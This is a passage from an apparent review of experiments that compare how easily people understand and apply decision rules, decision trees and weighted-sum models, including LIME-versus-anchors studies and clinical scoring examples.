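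A checklist whose items are worth one point each can still give one finding more weight than another if the items overlap. The system's checklist for the risk of death in cystic fibrosis gives one point if a measure of lung function (FEV₁) is at most 50 per cent of the expected value, and another if it is at most 30 per cent. Two points mean high risk. Anyone at or below 30 per cent gets both points, so meeting that item is enough for a high-risk rating, even though the checklist presents it as one item among four.

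Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues make memorability part of their definition of a usable score, but they didn't test anyone's memory. They surveyed 18 clinicians, who compared four AgentScore checklists with scores from FasterRisk, a method that uses whole-number weights. In 71 per cent of 72 judgements, the clinicians thought the checklist would be easier to apply at the bedside under time pressure, but only a third of the clinicians gave the same answer for all four tasks. They rated the importance of memorability at 3.22 out of 5, which was not statistically distinguishable from neutral. They rated their willingness to use a score that requires mental arithmetic at 3.89, compared with 4.33 for one-point checklists.

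The clinicians did not apply the scores to patients or recall them later. The rules also differed between the two kinds of score, so the preference may partly reflect which findings the checklists used. Since both kinds are sums, the survey supports small weights over larger ones but does not compare sums with sufficient rules. Bin Rawshan and colleagues address whether people remember weights more easily than rules in a study discussed below.

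People who prefer a single deciding rule reply that such rules can be as simple as these scores and predict better. Letham and colleagues built a seven-line decision list for predicting stroke from the records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation. Each line gives a risk, such as 58.9 per cent for patients over 60 with paralysis on one side of the body, so the reader gets a probability without adding anything. The list had an average AUC of 0.756, against 0.721 for CHADS₂. Letham and colleagues describe the list as being as interpretable as CHADS₂, but they base this on its length rather than on a test with readers.

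The list also had advantages over CHADS₂ that were unrelated to its form. Letham and colleagues' method chose from more than 4,000 possible factors and learned from the same database that supplied the test patients, whereas the designers of CHADS₂ had chosen five factors by hand years earlier. A logistic regression, which is a weighted sum, learned from the same data as the list and did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.767. However, it was not a short points score, and Letham and colleagues did not count it as interpretable.

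## What cognitive-load studies found within each kind of model

Neither side's argument establishes how much effort it takes a reader to keep a running total, which has to be measured in experiments. Papers that call sufficient rules easier tend to cite five experiments from 2016 to 2020, none of which included an additive rule ensemble. Four used only rules that decide without any adding, and the fifth used only weighted sums drawn as charts. The experiments do show what makes a model of a given kind harder to read, and some of those findings bear indirectly on the comparison between kinds.

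### Rules with and without an order

For their 2016 study, Lakkaraju and colleagues recruited 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford, who already knew how "and", "or" and "else" work in rules. Each student saw either a decision set or a decision list for diagnosing disease and answered twelve questions about it. Ten were true-or-false questions about hypothetical patients. For each of the other two, the student wrote a short paragraph on what characterises patients with a particular disease.

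| | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Time per true-or-false answer | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

The set did better than the list on every measure, and by far the most on descriptions. The students' mistakes suggest that this was because many of them read the list as if it were a set. With either model, they most often wrote down a plain collection of conditions. That is the right way to describe a set, but a description of a list must also exclude the cases that earlier rules cover. This misreading of "else" needn't have anything to do with memory, since a student who never thinks of the earlier rules isn't struggling to keep them in mind.

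The extra minutes students spent describing the list may mostly reflect how much they had to write. Two people marked each description, and a correct one had to cover every rule for the disease and respect the structure of the model. A correct description of a list is therefore longer, because it has to mention the exclusions. Students who got it right spent about 3.3 seconds per word with the list and 3.6 with the set. The list's average of 397 seconds also comes from very few correct descriptions, only about seven if the students divided about evenly between the two models. The eight-second difference on the true-or-false questions is about twice its standard error, which makes it much less certain than the difference in accuracy.

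One of the paper's sample questions is about a smoker with a respiratory illness: "can you be absolutely sure that this patient suffers from Lung Cancer?" With the paper's decision set, the answer is no, because the rule also requires the patient to be at least 50. Questions like this require students to judge whether certain facts are sufficient for an answer, which is the property that defines a sufficient rule. A student using a decision set looks for a rule whose conditions are all among the facts, and a student using a decision list must also check that no earlier rule could apply.

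Readers would do badly on such questions if they were given a sum. For example, a question might ask whether a fever and a stiff neck are enough to guarantee a referral. With the three-rule referral set, the reader can answer yes from the first line. With the ensemble, the reader has to think of the worst case, in which the patient is also improving, and work out that the score would then be −0.2. If the question described the patient completely, the reader would only have to add three weights. Sums would therefore look harder in an experiment that used sufficiency questions to compare them with sets than in one that used forward simulation.

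Even a decision set doesn't always justify being "absolutely sure", because a tie-breaker settles conflicts between its rules. In the printed example, a 65-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and a high body-mass index satisfies one rule for lung cancer and another for diabetes, and the printed rules don't show which takes precedence.

The two models differed in more than order. The set came from Lakkaraju and colleagues' own method, which favours short rules that seldom overlap. The list came from the method Letham and colleagues used to predict strokes. The set had rules for all six diseases in the data, but the list had none for two rare blood cancers. A cleaner test of order would give both groups the same model, with "else" between the rules for one group and each rule's full conditions spelled out for the other. The study is still good evidence that people can describe a class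 better from a set like the one tested than from such a list.

### Longer sets, new concepts and repeated terms

A group at Harvard and Google studied which kinds of complexity most slow people down when they use a decision set. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, tested only verification, in which people check whether a given answer follows from the rules. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, added forward simulation and "what if" questions.

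Both studies were about aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about food or medicine. In the recipe version of the verification task, participants saw facts about an alien, such as that it was coughing at the weekend, rules about what it liked to eat, and a suggested meal. They had to say whether the meal would satisfy the alien. The clinical version replaced the facts with symptoms and the food with drugs. The researchers wrote the rules by hand and kept them on the screen while participants answered. A rule's output could be a combination, such as "vegetables and candy or spices", so these rule sets were more complicated than ones that only output yes or no.

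The researchers varied three things:

- the size of the set, from 2 to 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each output
- the number of new concepts, from 1 to 5, such as "windy" for "checking the news or coughing"
- the number of times that the facts about the alien appeared in the rules

They either named each new concept and defined it on its own line, or wrote out its full definition wherever it appeared in the rules.

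Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 online workers and analysed the answers of 452. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 but analysed only 367, because most of the others got practice questions wrong. The results therefore describe people who were already fairly comfortable with logical rules. This table gives the estimated effect of each change on response time, in seconds, for people who answered correctly:

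| Change | 2018, recipes | 2018, clinical | 2019, recipes | 2019, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in each output | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Concepts spelled out instead of named | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the facts | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

New concepts added the most time in both studies, and the effect was statistically significant in all four experiments that tested it. Extra lines also slowed people down, though in 2019 this effect was significant in only one of the two domains. Repetition had little effect, and the effect was not significant in 2019. Each extra line added about three times as much time in the first study as in the second, even though the same group ran both with similar materials, so there is no standard number of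 seconds per rule for designers to use.

Complexity had much less effect on accuracy. In the 2019 study, none of the three kinds of complexity changed it significantly. In the clinical version of the 2018 study, accuracy fell as the sets got longer but rose as they gained concepts, perhaps because the harder questions made people concentrate. The instructions in both studies put accuracy ahead of speed, so people seem to have slowed down instead of making mistakes. When Lage and colleagues tried time limits in pilot studies, accuracy dropped sharply because people guessed as time ran out.

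Participants mostly gave higher difficulty ratings to questions that took them longer to answer. On the five-point scale in the 2019 study, going from two lines to ten raised the difficulty rating by about 0.4 points, and going from one new concept to five raised it by 0.7 to 1 point. But the participants were paid online workers, who earn more per hour when they finish quickly. Lage and colleagues acknowledge that this may be one reason the participants preferred the faster questions.

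The task affected difficulty at least as much as the length of the model did. In the 2019 size experiments, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer a "what if" question than to do forward simulation, while eight extra lines in the model added only 8 or 9 seconds. People also made more mistakes on "what if" questions and rated them about one point harder.

People were 8 to 15 seconds faster with a single complex line than with several simpler lines that used named concepts and built on each other. Both teams had expected names to save time. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory, and that an item can be a meaningful group. The letters CIAFBINSA, for example, are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. By the same reasoning, "windy" should be easier to handle than "checking the news or coughing". People also seemed to like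 the single line better, but the evidence for this is weaker. In 2018 it scored about a third of a point higher on a ten-point scale, which is not significant after correction for the number of tests. In 2019 people rated it significantly easier in one of the two domains.

Named concepts slowed people down partly because each one needs an extra line to define it. The sets had three concepts on average, so naming them added about three lines. At the 2018 rates, three lines would take 10 or 11 seconds, which is most of the difference in that study. At the 2019 rates, they would take only 3 or 4 seconds of the 8 to 13 second difference, so something else must have slowed people down too. People had to find the definition and then the rule that used the name, which Lage and colleagues suggest made the set harder to scan. The names were also new and appeared only a couple of times. Grouping letters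 as CIA helps people who already know what the CIA is and have to remember the letters, but in these studies the rules were on the screen, so nobody had to remember them.

Methods for building decision sets, such as Lakkaraju and colleagues', try to stop rules from overlapping. Because repetition had only a small effect, Lage and colleagues suggest that designers' effort might be better spent on limiting length and new concepts. That advice shouldn't be extended to weighted rules, where overlap could easily make interpretation harder because each extra rule that fires means another weight to add.

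Even within one kind of model, the ranking of simplicity measures may depend on the data. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, 2018) describes a method that uses people's performance to choose between models. Different measures tended to do best on different datasets.

### Five rule-based models and one class of students

*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (Wang, 2017) reports a test that is closer to ordinary use, because participants applied the models to cases. In a multi-value rule, one condition can list several values, such as "lives in California, Texas, Arizona or Oregon". If each condition allowed only one value, it would take eight rules to cover people who live in one of those states and are married or divorced.

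Wang sent an online quiz to 70 undergraduates in a machine learning class, and 66 passed a screening question about rules. Each student saw a model from each of five methods, all built to predict credit card default, and used it to work out predictions for two people. The recorded time covers both understanding the model and making the two predictions. Wang, in *Multi-value Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification with Feature-Efficient Representations* (2018), presents the same test and gives these average model sizes:

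| Method | Conditions | Variables | Time students took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-value rule sets | 10 | 5 | shortest |
| Bayesian rule sets | 17 | 8 | slightly longer |
| Scalable Bayesian rule lists | 15 | 10 | third |
| Ripper | 23 | 12 | more than twice the shortest |
| CBA | 35 | 6 | more than twice the shortest |

Students were most accurate with the Bayesian and multi-value rule sets at the top of the table, and least accurate with the rule lists. None of the five methods required them to add weights.

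Students mostly took longer with models that had more conditions. The exception was the rule lists, which took longer than the Bayesian rule sets despite having slightly fewer conditions. Wang suggests that the "else-if" structure made the lists harder to understand, which would fit the results of Lakkaraju and colleagues. But the lists also used more variables. Wang describes the other four methods as unordered, but Lakkaraju and colleagues treat CBA as producing ordered lists. If the students saw CBA's rules in order too, order alone can't explain why they did worst with the rule lists.

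According to the 2017 abstract, using fewer variables "reduces the cognitive load to understand the decision process". The test doesn't establish this, because the models with the fewest variables, multi-value rule sets, also had the fewest conditions, and either could explain the short times. CBA used only six variables, nearly as few as the fastest method, but it had 35 conditions and was one of the two slowest. This suggests that the number of conditions predicts time better, at least among these five. In the 2018 abstract, Wang gives the benefit of using fewer variables as a lower cost of collecting and storing data. Wang also writes there that the paper does not claim multi-value rules are more interpretable than single-value ones.

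### Making a sum simpler

The study that deals most explicitly with cognitive load, *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020), looked at weighted sums. It started from two existing ways to show how a model predicts house prices. A sparse linear model gives each variable a single weight, which the study drew as a lollipop (a bar ending in a dot). A generalized additive model, or GAM, gives each variable its own curve and adds up the values read from the curves. The study's own method, also called COGAM, keeps curves for some variables, uses single weights for others and drops the rest.

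They defined load as a count of visual chunks. A curve has one chunk for each stretch between turning points, so a curve that rises, falls and rises again has three. Straight lines and lollipops have weights of their own, α and β:

> load ∝ stretches of curve + α × straight-line graphs + β × lollipops

To estimate the weights, Abdul and colleagues ran a separate study in which 305 people each examined one of 27 charts for as long as they wanted, knowing that it would disappear before the questions. A statistical model related the logarithm of viewing time to what the chart contained. One stretch of curve added 0.039 to that logarithm, a lollipop 0.048 and a straight line on its own graph 0.071. They suggest that the straight line took longer than a stretch of curve because people take in several stretches of a curve at once. The model, which also allowed for people's age and how well they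 remembered the chart, explained about a third of the variation in time.

This study measures load as the time it takes to memorise a picture. That is closer to a measure of memory than anything in the alien experiments, but it doesn't measure the load of keeping a total in mind while checking the next rule.

In the main study, 398 of the 1,858 people who started passed a chart-reading test. They each saw a sparse linear model, a COGAM or a full GAM, with 120 to 131 people listed in each group. After studying the chart, they drew the curves or set the weights from memory and matched shapes to variable names. Then, with the chart visible again, they answered questions of the form "if this factor changes from a to b, by how much does the price change?"

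People studied the charts of the linear model and the COGAM for less time than the chart of the full GAM, and drew them more accurately from memory. They recognised all three equally well. But when they used the charts to work out what a change would do, they were most accurate with the full GAM, less accurate with the COGAM and least accurate with the linear model.

The representation, as well as any loss of detail in the model, made people's answers less accurate. The COGAM that Abdul and colleagues chose predicted house prices about as accurately as the full GAM, yet people answered less accurately with it. They could compare two heights on a curve, but with a lollipop they had to multiply the weight by the size of the change. One participant complained of having to do "a large portion of the math", and another found the negative weights confusing. Additive rule ensembles don't require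 this multiplication, because a rule either fires or doesn't, but negative weights are still a problem.

These differences did not appear in participants' ratings of the mental effort of studying the charts, which averaged 5.77 out of 7 and did not differ significantly between the three kinds. Most people apparently found any of the charts demanding, and each saw only one kind, so they had no other to compare it with. Ratings of how easy the charts were to understand did differ significantly, but the paper contradicts itself on which kind people found easiest. If Abdul and colleagues had measured cognitive load only by rated effort, they would have concluded that simplifying the charts did not affect it.

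In an additive model, the effect of changing one variable doesn't depend on the others, so participants could answer each question from a single curve or lollipop. This is a real advantage of additive models, and participants used it. But because no question required a total, the study didn't measure how hard it is to add up the parts, even though it was about cognitive load in additive models. Readers usually need the total to tell whether a weighted model's output is yes or no.

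### From one form to the other

Some of these results have been generalized too far. Lage and colleagues write in their conference paper that decision sets have been "demonstrated to be more interpretable than other forms of logic-based models", but the evidence they cite is Lakkaraju and colleagues' comparison with only one other form, decision lists. Lage and colleagues are more careful at the end of the paper, where they leave it to future studies to find out whether their own results hold for other kinds of model and whether some kinds are inherently more interpretable.

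These studies can help someone choose between two decision sets. The shorter set will probably be quicker to apply, and if the rules use an unfamiliar concept only once or twice, it is better to spell it out than to name it. Someone drawing a chart of an additive model should first decide whether people will need to remember it or use it to answer "what if" questions. The studies don't help with choosing between a decision set and an additive model, because none of them varied whether a single rule decides the outcome or the evidence adds up.

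In the referral example, the five-rule ensemble and its eight-rule equivalent both give "no" for the improving patient with a fever and a stiff neck. The reader has to check three more lines with the eight sufficient rules, but has to update the total three times with the ensemble. At the rates from the alien experiments, checking three lines takes between 3 and 11 seconds, so the eight rules would be quicker only if each addition took more than about 1 to 4 seconds. This estimate is rough, since rules about aliens are not much like rules about patients. The larger problem is that nobody in these studies timed an addition, so the results on length can't show which model is quicker to use.

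The experiments don't show whether keeping a running total slows people down more or less than using a named concept. Both are intermediate results that the reader needs for the next step. But the aliens' concepts were written on the screen, and searching for them may be what slowed people down. A running total isn't written anywhere unless the reader writes it down, so it might slow people more because they have to remember it, or less because they don't have to search for it.

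Layout also complicates the comparison. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, a more recent study, 22 clinicians diagnosed lung disease with a conversational AI that explained its decisions in several formats. They reported the lowest load with decision trees and the highest with flowcharts, although both have the reader follow branches. The format had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy. If load can differ that much between two branching diagrams, researchers who print sufficient rules as sentences and weighted rules as a table could easily mistake an effect of layout for an effect of adding up evidence.

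## Experiments that compare rules with weighted sums directly

Three experiments from 2018 to 2020 compared decisive rules with weighted sums, and their results don't agree. In one, people did better with a decision tree than with a logistic regression. The other two tested short rules and lists of weights as explanations of a more complicated model. The results favoured the rules in one and leaned towards the weights in the other. Bin Rawshan and colleagues, who ran their own experiment on rules and weights in 2026, conclude from all three that neither form is always better.

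### Three models worked by hand

In 2019, Slack and colleagues paid 1,000 people on the recruitment site Prolific to work out the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, which feeds the results of several weighted sums into further sums. They analysed the answers of the 930 who got a simple addition right and said afterwards that they had made a full effort. Each person saw the three models in random order, and each model was built from a different dataset.

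For each model, participants first worked out whether the output was yes or no for a given set of numbers. Then one number changed, and they had to give the new output. For the regression and the network, they could see their earlier calculations but had no boxes for new ones. Slack and colleagues balanced the cases so that guessing would be right half the time on either task.

| Correct answers, out of 930 | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
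|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| After the change | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

People did better with the tree than with the regression on all three measures, by margins far too large to be due to chance. The raw percentages understate the difference, because guessing would get 50 per cent right. If a share s of people work out the answer and the rest guess at random, the share of correct answers is s + (1 − s)/2. On that assumption, 54 per cent of people worked out the original case for the tree, 27 per cent for the regression and 20 per cent for the network. The assumption is crude, since someone who makes an arithmetic mistake isn't guessing at random, but it suggests that the tree was about twice as usable as the regression.

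The network's results are a reason to doubt that arithmetic was the main obstacle. If it had been, people should have done much worse with the network than with the regression, because the network example printed in the paper requires seven weighted sums and the regression requires only one. On the original case they did only slightly worse, and the difference was not statistically significant. Slack and colleagues suspect that some participants never understood the regression and network tasks, in which case extra arithmetic would have made little difference to them. The extra arithmetic did take time, and some people spent more than half an hour on a network. After the change, answers for the network were no better than guesses.

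Slack and colleagues invented data simple enough for every model to classify all the test cases correctly, so their experiment compares equally accurate models. This comparison should suit weighted sums best. One printed tree needs a path of ten questions to handle just two variables, whereas a regression would have two weights and a constant. People still did better with trees, presumably because a reader has to follow only one path through the diagram.

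### Counting operations

Before the experiment, Slack and colleagues predicted that people would be slower and less accurate when a computer needs more operations to run the model. For a tree, they counted three operations at each question: looking up a value, checking whether the path has ended, and comparing the value with a threshold. They added two more at the end, so a path of five questions takes 17 operations and a path of ten takes 32. The count for a regression or a network depends only on its size, so it is the same for every case.

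People did take longer as the count rose. Accuracy clearly fell with the count only among the trees, where people made more mistakes on longer paths. Since a path through a tree is a sufficient rule with one condition per question, this is some evidence that decisive rules also get harder as they get longer. (A fault in the survey lost the data for two of the eight cases on one of the trees.)

Accuracy showed no clear trend among the regressions or among the networks. Each model type covered a narrow range of operation counts, and the two ranges did not overlap, so the data can't separate the effect of more operations from the effect of model type. The paper's general finding that accuracy falls as operations increase may partly reflect that people did best with trees and worst with networks.

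The count also treats all operations as equally demanding, although comparing a number with a threshold is much easier than multiplying −218 by 0.2. An older psychology study, *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice* (Bettman, Johnson and Payne, 1988), handled this better by letting each kind of step differ in difficulty. Seven people were trained to choose between job candidates using six prescribed methods. The number of steps in each method, adjusted for their difficulty, predicted both response times and ratings of effort well.

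### Adding without multiplying

The regression page in the 2019 experiment involved much more than adding. In the printed example, participants had to multiply −218 by 0.2, −220 by −0.09 and three other inputs by their own weights, writing each product in a box. They then added the five products and a constant of 0.02 to get a total, t, and worked out this formula:

> 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−t))

The page suggested typing the formula into Google, and the output was yes if the result was at least 0.5. Participants could have skipped this calculation and checked the sign of the total, t, because the result is at least 0.5 exactly when t is at least zero. The page didn't tell them this. On the tree page, they only had to follow arrows.

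People using an additive rule ensemble have to add but, unlike those using a regression model, don't have to multiply. Bettman and colleagues' method of counting steps gives an idea of how much work multiplication adds. To choose between four candidates on three qualities, a person who multiplies every rating by a weight needs 24 reads, 12 multiplications, 8 additions and 3 comparisons. A person who just adds up the ratings needs about half as many steps: 12 reads, 8 additions and 3 comparisons. A rule ensemble takes somewhere between the two, since its readers still have to look up the weights. The regression results therefore probably overstate how hard it is to use an additive rule ensemble.

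They are also poor evidence about working memory. On the regression page, people wrote every product and the total in boxes, so they had very little to remember. The boxes removed the need to keep a running total in mind, which is the main difficulty cited in the argument for sufficient rules, but left other difficulties, such as negative decimals and an unfamiliar formula.

People make mistakes even when a score requires only addition and no multiplication. On many hospital wards, nurses give points to a patient's vital signs, such as pulse and breathing rate, and add them up on paper to decide whether to call for help. *‘Errors’ and omissions in paper-based early warning scores*, an older study of this practice, cites earlier work in which more than 20 per cent of the totals were wrong. The figure is hard to generalise because staff had left many totals blank. People also make many mistakes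 in giving the points, before they add anything up, and the error rate depends on how complex the scoring system is.

Methods without any adding can also lead to errors. In the 1988 study, the largest share of all errors, 32.2 per cent, came from elimination by aspects, compared with 27.1 per cent from multiplying and adding. In elimination by aspects, people find the most important quality, drop every candidate who falls below a cut-off on it, and move on to the next most important. Bettman and colleagues counted both wrong choices and repeated departures from the prescribed order of steps as errors, so people had more ways to make an error when a method had a strict order.

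The tree is also an imperfect stand-in for a sufficient rule set. Its arrows show the reader which question comes next, and reaching a "no" needn't take longer than reaching a "yes". An unordered set has neither advantage. Slack and colleagues mention a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson in which people judged trees more understandable than rule-based models. The 2019 result supports sufficient sets only if people find sets about as easy as trees, and the 2011 study is evidence against that.

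### Short rules and local weights as explanations

The other two experiments used explanations of individual predictions by a model too complex for people to work through by hand. One method, LIME, fits a small weighted sum to the model's behaviour on similar cases and shows the reader a few features of the case, each with a weight. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who invented LIME, proposed an alternative in *Anchors* (2018). An anchor is a rule whose conditions the case meets. Among similar cases that also meet them, the model gives the same answer at least 95 per cent of the time. One of their anchors for a loan model predicts a bad loan if the applicant's credit score is 649 or lower.

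Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors and LIME on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students predicted what a model would do on new cases, first without explanations and then after seeing one or two. The researchers told them to predict only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Two models used tables of data, one on people's incomes and the other on whether released prisoners were arrested again. A third model answered questions about pictures. Each student used anchors for one dataset and LIME for the other. They also used anchors for one of the two pictures and LIME for the other.

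| Task | Correct when they answered, LIME | Correct when they answered, anchors | Cases answered, LIME | Cases answered, anchors | Seconds per prediction, LIME | Seconds per prediction, anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one explanation | 68% | 100% | 89% | 43% | 28.5 | 13.0 |
| Income, two | 90% | 87% | 79% | 62% | 37.8 | 10.5 |
| Rearrest, one | 98% | 98% | 55% | 25% | 24.6 | 14.4 |
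| Rearrest, two | 73% | 96% | 63% | 45% | 24.4 | 19.2 |
| First picture | 58% | 93% | 72% | 32% | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Second picture | 76% | 99% | 54% | 27% | 11.1 | 3.7 |

Students were faster with anchors on every task, and when they did answer, they were usually right. Twenty-one of the 26 students preferred anchors, and many said that applying an anchor was easier than combining LIME's weights, especially with more than one explanation. Those comments are the most direct support in these experiments for the idea that adding evidence takes effort.

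But the students also answered far fewer questions with anchors. Multiplying the share of cases they answered by the share of those they got right roughly estimates the share of all cases they predicted correctly. With one explanation on the income data, that is about 61 per cent for LIME and 43 per cent for anchors, and LIME's figure is higher in all six rows. If students had tossed a coin instead of saying "I don't know" about income or rearrest, where there are only two possible answers, anchors would haveScored higher in two of those four comparisons and LIME in the other two.

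Ribeiro and colleagues reasonably reply that people who are often confident and wrong can hardly claim to understand a model. An anchor makes it obvious when it doesn't apply, and the students used this well. For a doctor or a judge, knowing when not to answer could matter more than answering every question. But making this obvious is a different advantage from being easy to work out. It may also explain some of the speed, if the recorded times include cases where a student quickly saw that the anchor didn't apply and chose "I don't know".

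LIME's weights are reliable only for cases similar to the one it explains, and the reader can't tell how similar a case must be. An additive rule ensemble uses the same weights for every case. In one of the paper's examples, LIME gives "not" a positive weight in a sentence where the model's prediction is positive, as it is for "not bad". A reader who applied that weight to a sentence containing "not good" would be misled. Some of the students' mistakes with LIME may therefore have come from using weights where they didn't apply, and those mistakes wouldn't be evidence about how hard it is to add weights.

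Anchors work poorly when the evidence is finely balanced. The model gives one person in the income data a 57 per cent chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction has nine conditions, including country, race, occupation and marital status. Almost any change to this person would change the prediction, so only a very specific rule is sufficient. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that LIME may be the better choice in such cases. As in the example of five signs out of ten, a rule that settles the answer alone has to be long when many pieces of evidence each count a little.

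### A second test of anchors and LIME

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested the same two methods and three others under stricter conditions. The 32 participants, undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, gave 2,166 answers. The models predicted people's incomes from a table of data and classified film reviews as positive or negative.

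In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples of a model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They went back to the same 16 examples, now with explanations, and predicted the new cases again. In the other test, they saw a case and the model's prediction for it, and had to predict the output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. Any improvement between the two rounds should therefore come from the explanations. This table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

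| | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Income data, both tests | +11.3 | +5.0 |
| Film reviews, both tests | +1.0 | +1.7 |
| Forward test, both kinds of data | +5.7 | +0.9 |
| Altered cases, both kinds of data | +5.3 | +5.7 |

Only LIME's gain on the income data was statistically significant. Even on those data, the difference between LIME's gain and anchors' gain was about 6 points, with a standard error of about 6 points, so chance could easily have produced it. The experiment had 39 test sessions across ten combinations of method and data, or about four per combination. Hase and Bansal failed to find the advantage for anchors that Ribeiro and colleagues had reported, but they didn't establish an advantage for LIME either.

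Differences in design could explain much of the disagreement. Hase and Bansal made participants answer every question, arguing that an "I don't know" option favours explanations that apply to very few cases. Anchors had done best when participants had that option. Hase and Bansal also chose cases so that the model was wrong as often as it was right, so participants couldn't succeed by guessing the true answer. Ribeiro and colleagues used random cases, where guessing the true answer would often match the output of a reasonably accurate model.

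The display also spared people much of the adding. Each LIME explanation showed the weights, their sum, a baseline and the total. In one example, the model classifies a review that calls a film "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys". The five weights sum to −0.13 and the baseline is 0.54, so the total is 0.41 and the prediction is negative. The altered review replaces "cynical", which had a weight of −0.18, with "crass". If "crass" had no weight, the total would rise to 0.59 and the prediction would probably become positive. If it had about the same weight as "cynical", the prediction would stay negative. Estimating the weight of "crass" is harder than the arithmetic, which takes a single step.

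Anchors gave people less information when a case changed. For a review that began "A bittersweet film", the anchor was the word "bittersweet". The altered version said "teary" instead, so the anchor no longer applied and gave no information about the new prediction, which was negative. A complete set of sufficient rules avoids this problem, because readers can check the other rules if one stops applying, and use the default if none applies. Anchors did badly here partly because each one is a single rule, presented without the rest of such a set.

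Participants' opinions also differed between the experiments. Hase and Bansal's participants rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons on a seven-point scale. On average, they gave LIME 5.4 and anchors 5.0 for the income explanations, and 4.8 and 3.9 for the film explanations. But Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people did better with explanations they had rated more highly. This weakens the evidence from the 21 students who preferred anchors in 2018.

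### Newer comparisons

Two experiments from 2025 had far more participants than either test of anchors and LIME described above, but neither had people work out a model's output for new cases from rules and from weights. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed each of 438 people one of six kinds of explanation for a model that approves loans. Average comprehension scores were highest with LIME (41.2) and lowest with anchors (23.0). They were between 36 and 40 with three other displays that give each feature a contribution to the result.

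The questions suited LIME's format, so the gap isn't decisive. Participants had to say whether the model would approve the loan, which feature mattered most, and which features pushed the model towards yes or no. The last question accounted for 27.8 of LIME's 41.2 points. LIME's chart shows the direction and size of each feature's effect, so people could read off the answers, whereas an anchor lists the features that are enough for the prediction without showing how much each one contributes. For the approval question, LIME users could also see a bar chart of the model's predicted probabilities. The result is good evidence for giving weights to people who want to know how much each factor counted, but it doesn't show that weights are easier to apply to a new case.

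Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, measured cognitive load. They had 288 people decide on eight loan applications, either alone or with an AI's prediction, which in some conditions came with an explanation based on rules, features, similar examples or counterfactuals. Decisions were no more accurate with feature-based explanations than in the other conditions. People reported less load when the AI was more confident, and when they had counterfactual explanations and the AI was right. Accuracy in this task is a poor measure of how well people understood the explanations, because they were judging the loans rather than predicting the model's output, and could decide well without using the explanation or badly despite understanding it.

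No published experiment through 2026 appears to have given people the same rules in both forms, once as rules that each decide alone and once with weights to add. In every comparison so far, something else differed as well. The tree was shown as a diagram but the regression as a worksheet, and anchors covered fewer cases than people thought LIME's weights did. An experimenter could avoid this problem with the banknote ensemble described earlier, which has two rules, each with enough weight to produce a "no" by itself. One group could see the rules with their weights, and another could see "no if either rule fires". Both groups would have the same conditions and the same correct answers.

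## The view that the answer depends on the task, the data and memory

A third position is that neither form is easier in general. Bin Rawshan and colleagues argue that the better form depends on the task, the data, and whether people can see the explanation or have to remember it. Cau and Spano likewise find no strong advantage in earlier work for rules over feature-based explanations.

The result can also depend on what researchers measure. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), people were slower with decision trees than with maps of feature importance and ranked the trees lower, but made fewer consecutive mistakes with them. The maps gave people nothing to add up, so the study didn't compare trees with sums. Bin Rawshan and colleagues made that comparison by explaining the same AI system to some people with a decision tree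 and to others with linear weights.

### How students used trees and weights

The AI system was a small neural network that used six attributes to sort wines by quality or mushrooms by whether they were edible. The researchers called the two answers "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew about wine or mushrooms. One explanation was a tree, a flowchart of questions such as whether the alcohol content was above 11 per cent. The other gave each attribute a weight. People had to multiply each value by its weight, then add up the products and a constant. A total above zero meant Type 2.

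To find out how people use these explanations, the researchers first asked 24 undergraduates to think aloud while working through ten forward and ten counterfactual cases with each kind. In the forward cases, the students predicted the AI's answer without the explanation, then with it, and then saw the correct answer.

Some students used the weights to do a rough calculation, multiplying and adding but rounding the numbers and ignoring attributes that contributed little. This worked badly when the total was close to zero, and one student said "the exact math involved is too complicated for me".

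Other students looked at whether each weight was positive or negative, and at a bar showing whether the attribute's value was high or low, without multiplying the two. One student took a large width as a sign of Type 1 because the weight for width was negative. Students could adjust their sense of how much each attribute mattered as they saw more correct answers.

The argument about working memory depends on readers of a sum keeping a running total, but students who judged by sign and size did not keep one. They avoided that load but lost some accuracy. In the referral example, the patient with a fever and a stiff neck who is improving has two findings for referral and a smaller one against. A reader who judged by sign and size, and forgot the constant of −2.0, would refer this patient, although the score is −0.2.

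With the tree, students had one strategy for forward cases, which was to start at the top and follow the path.

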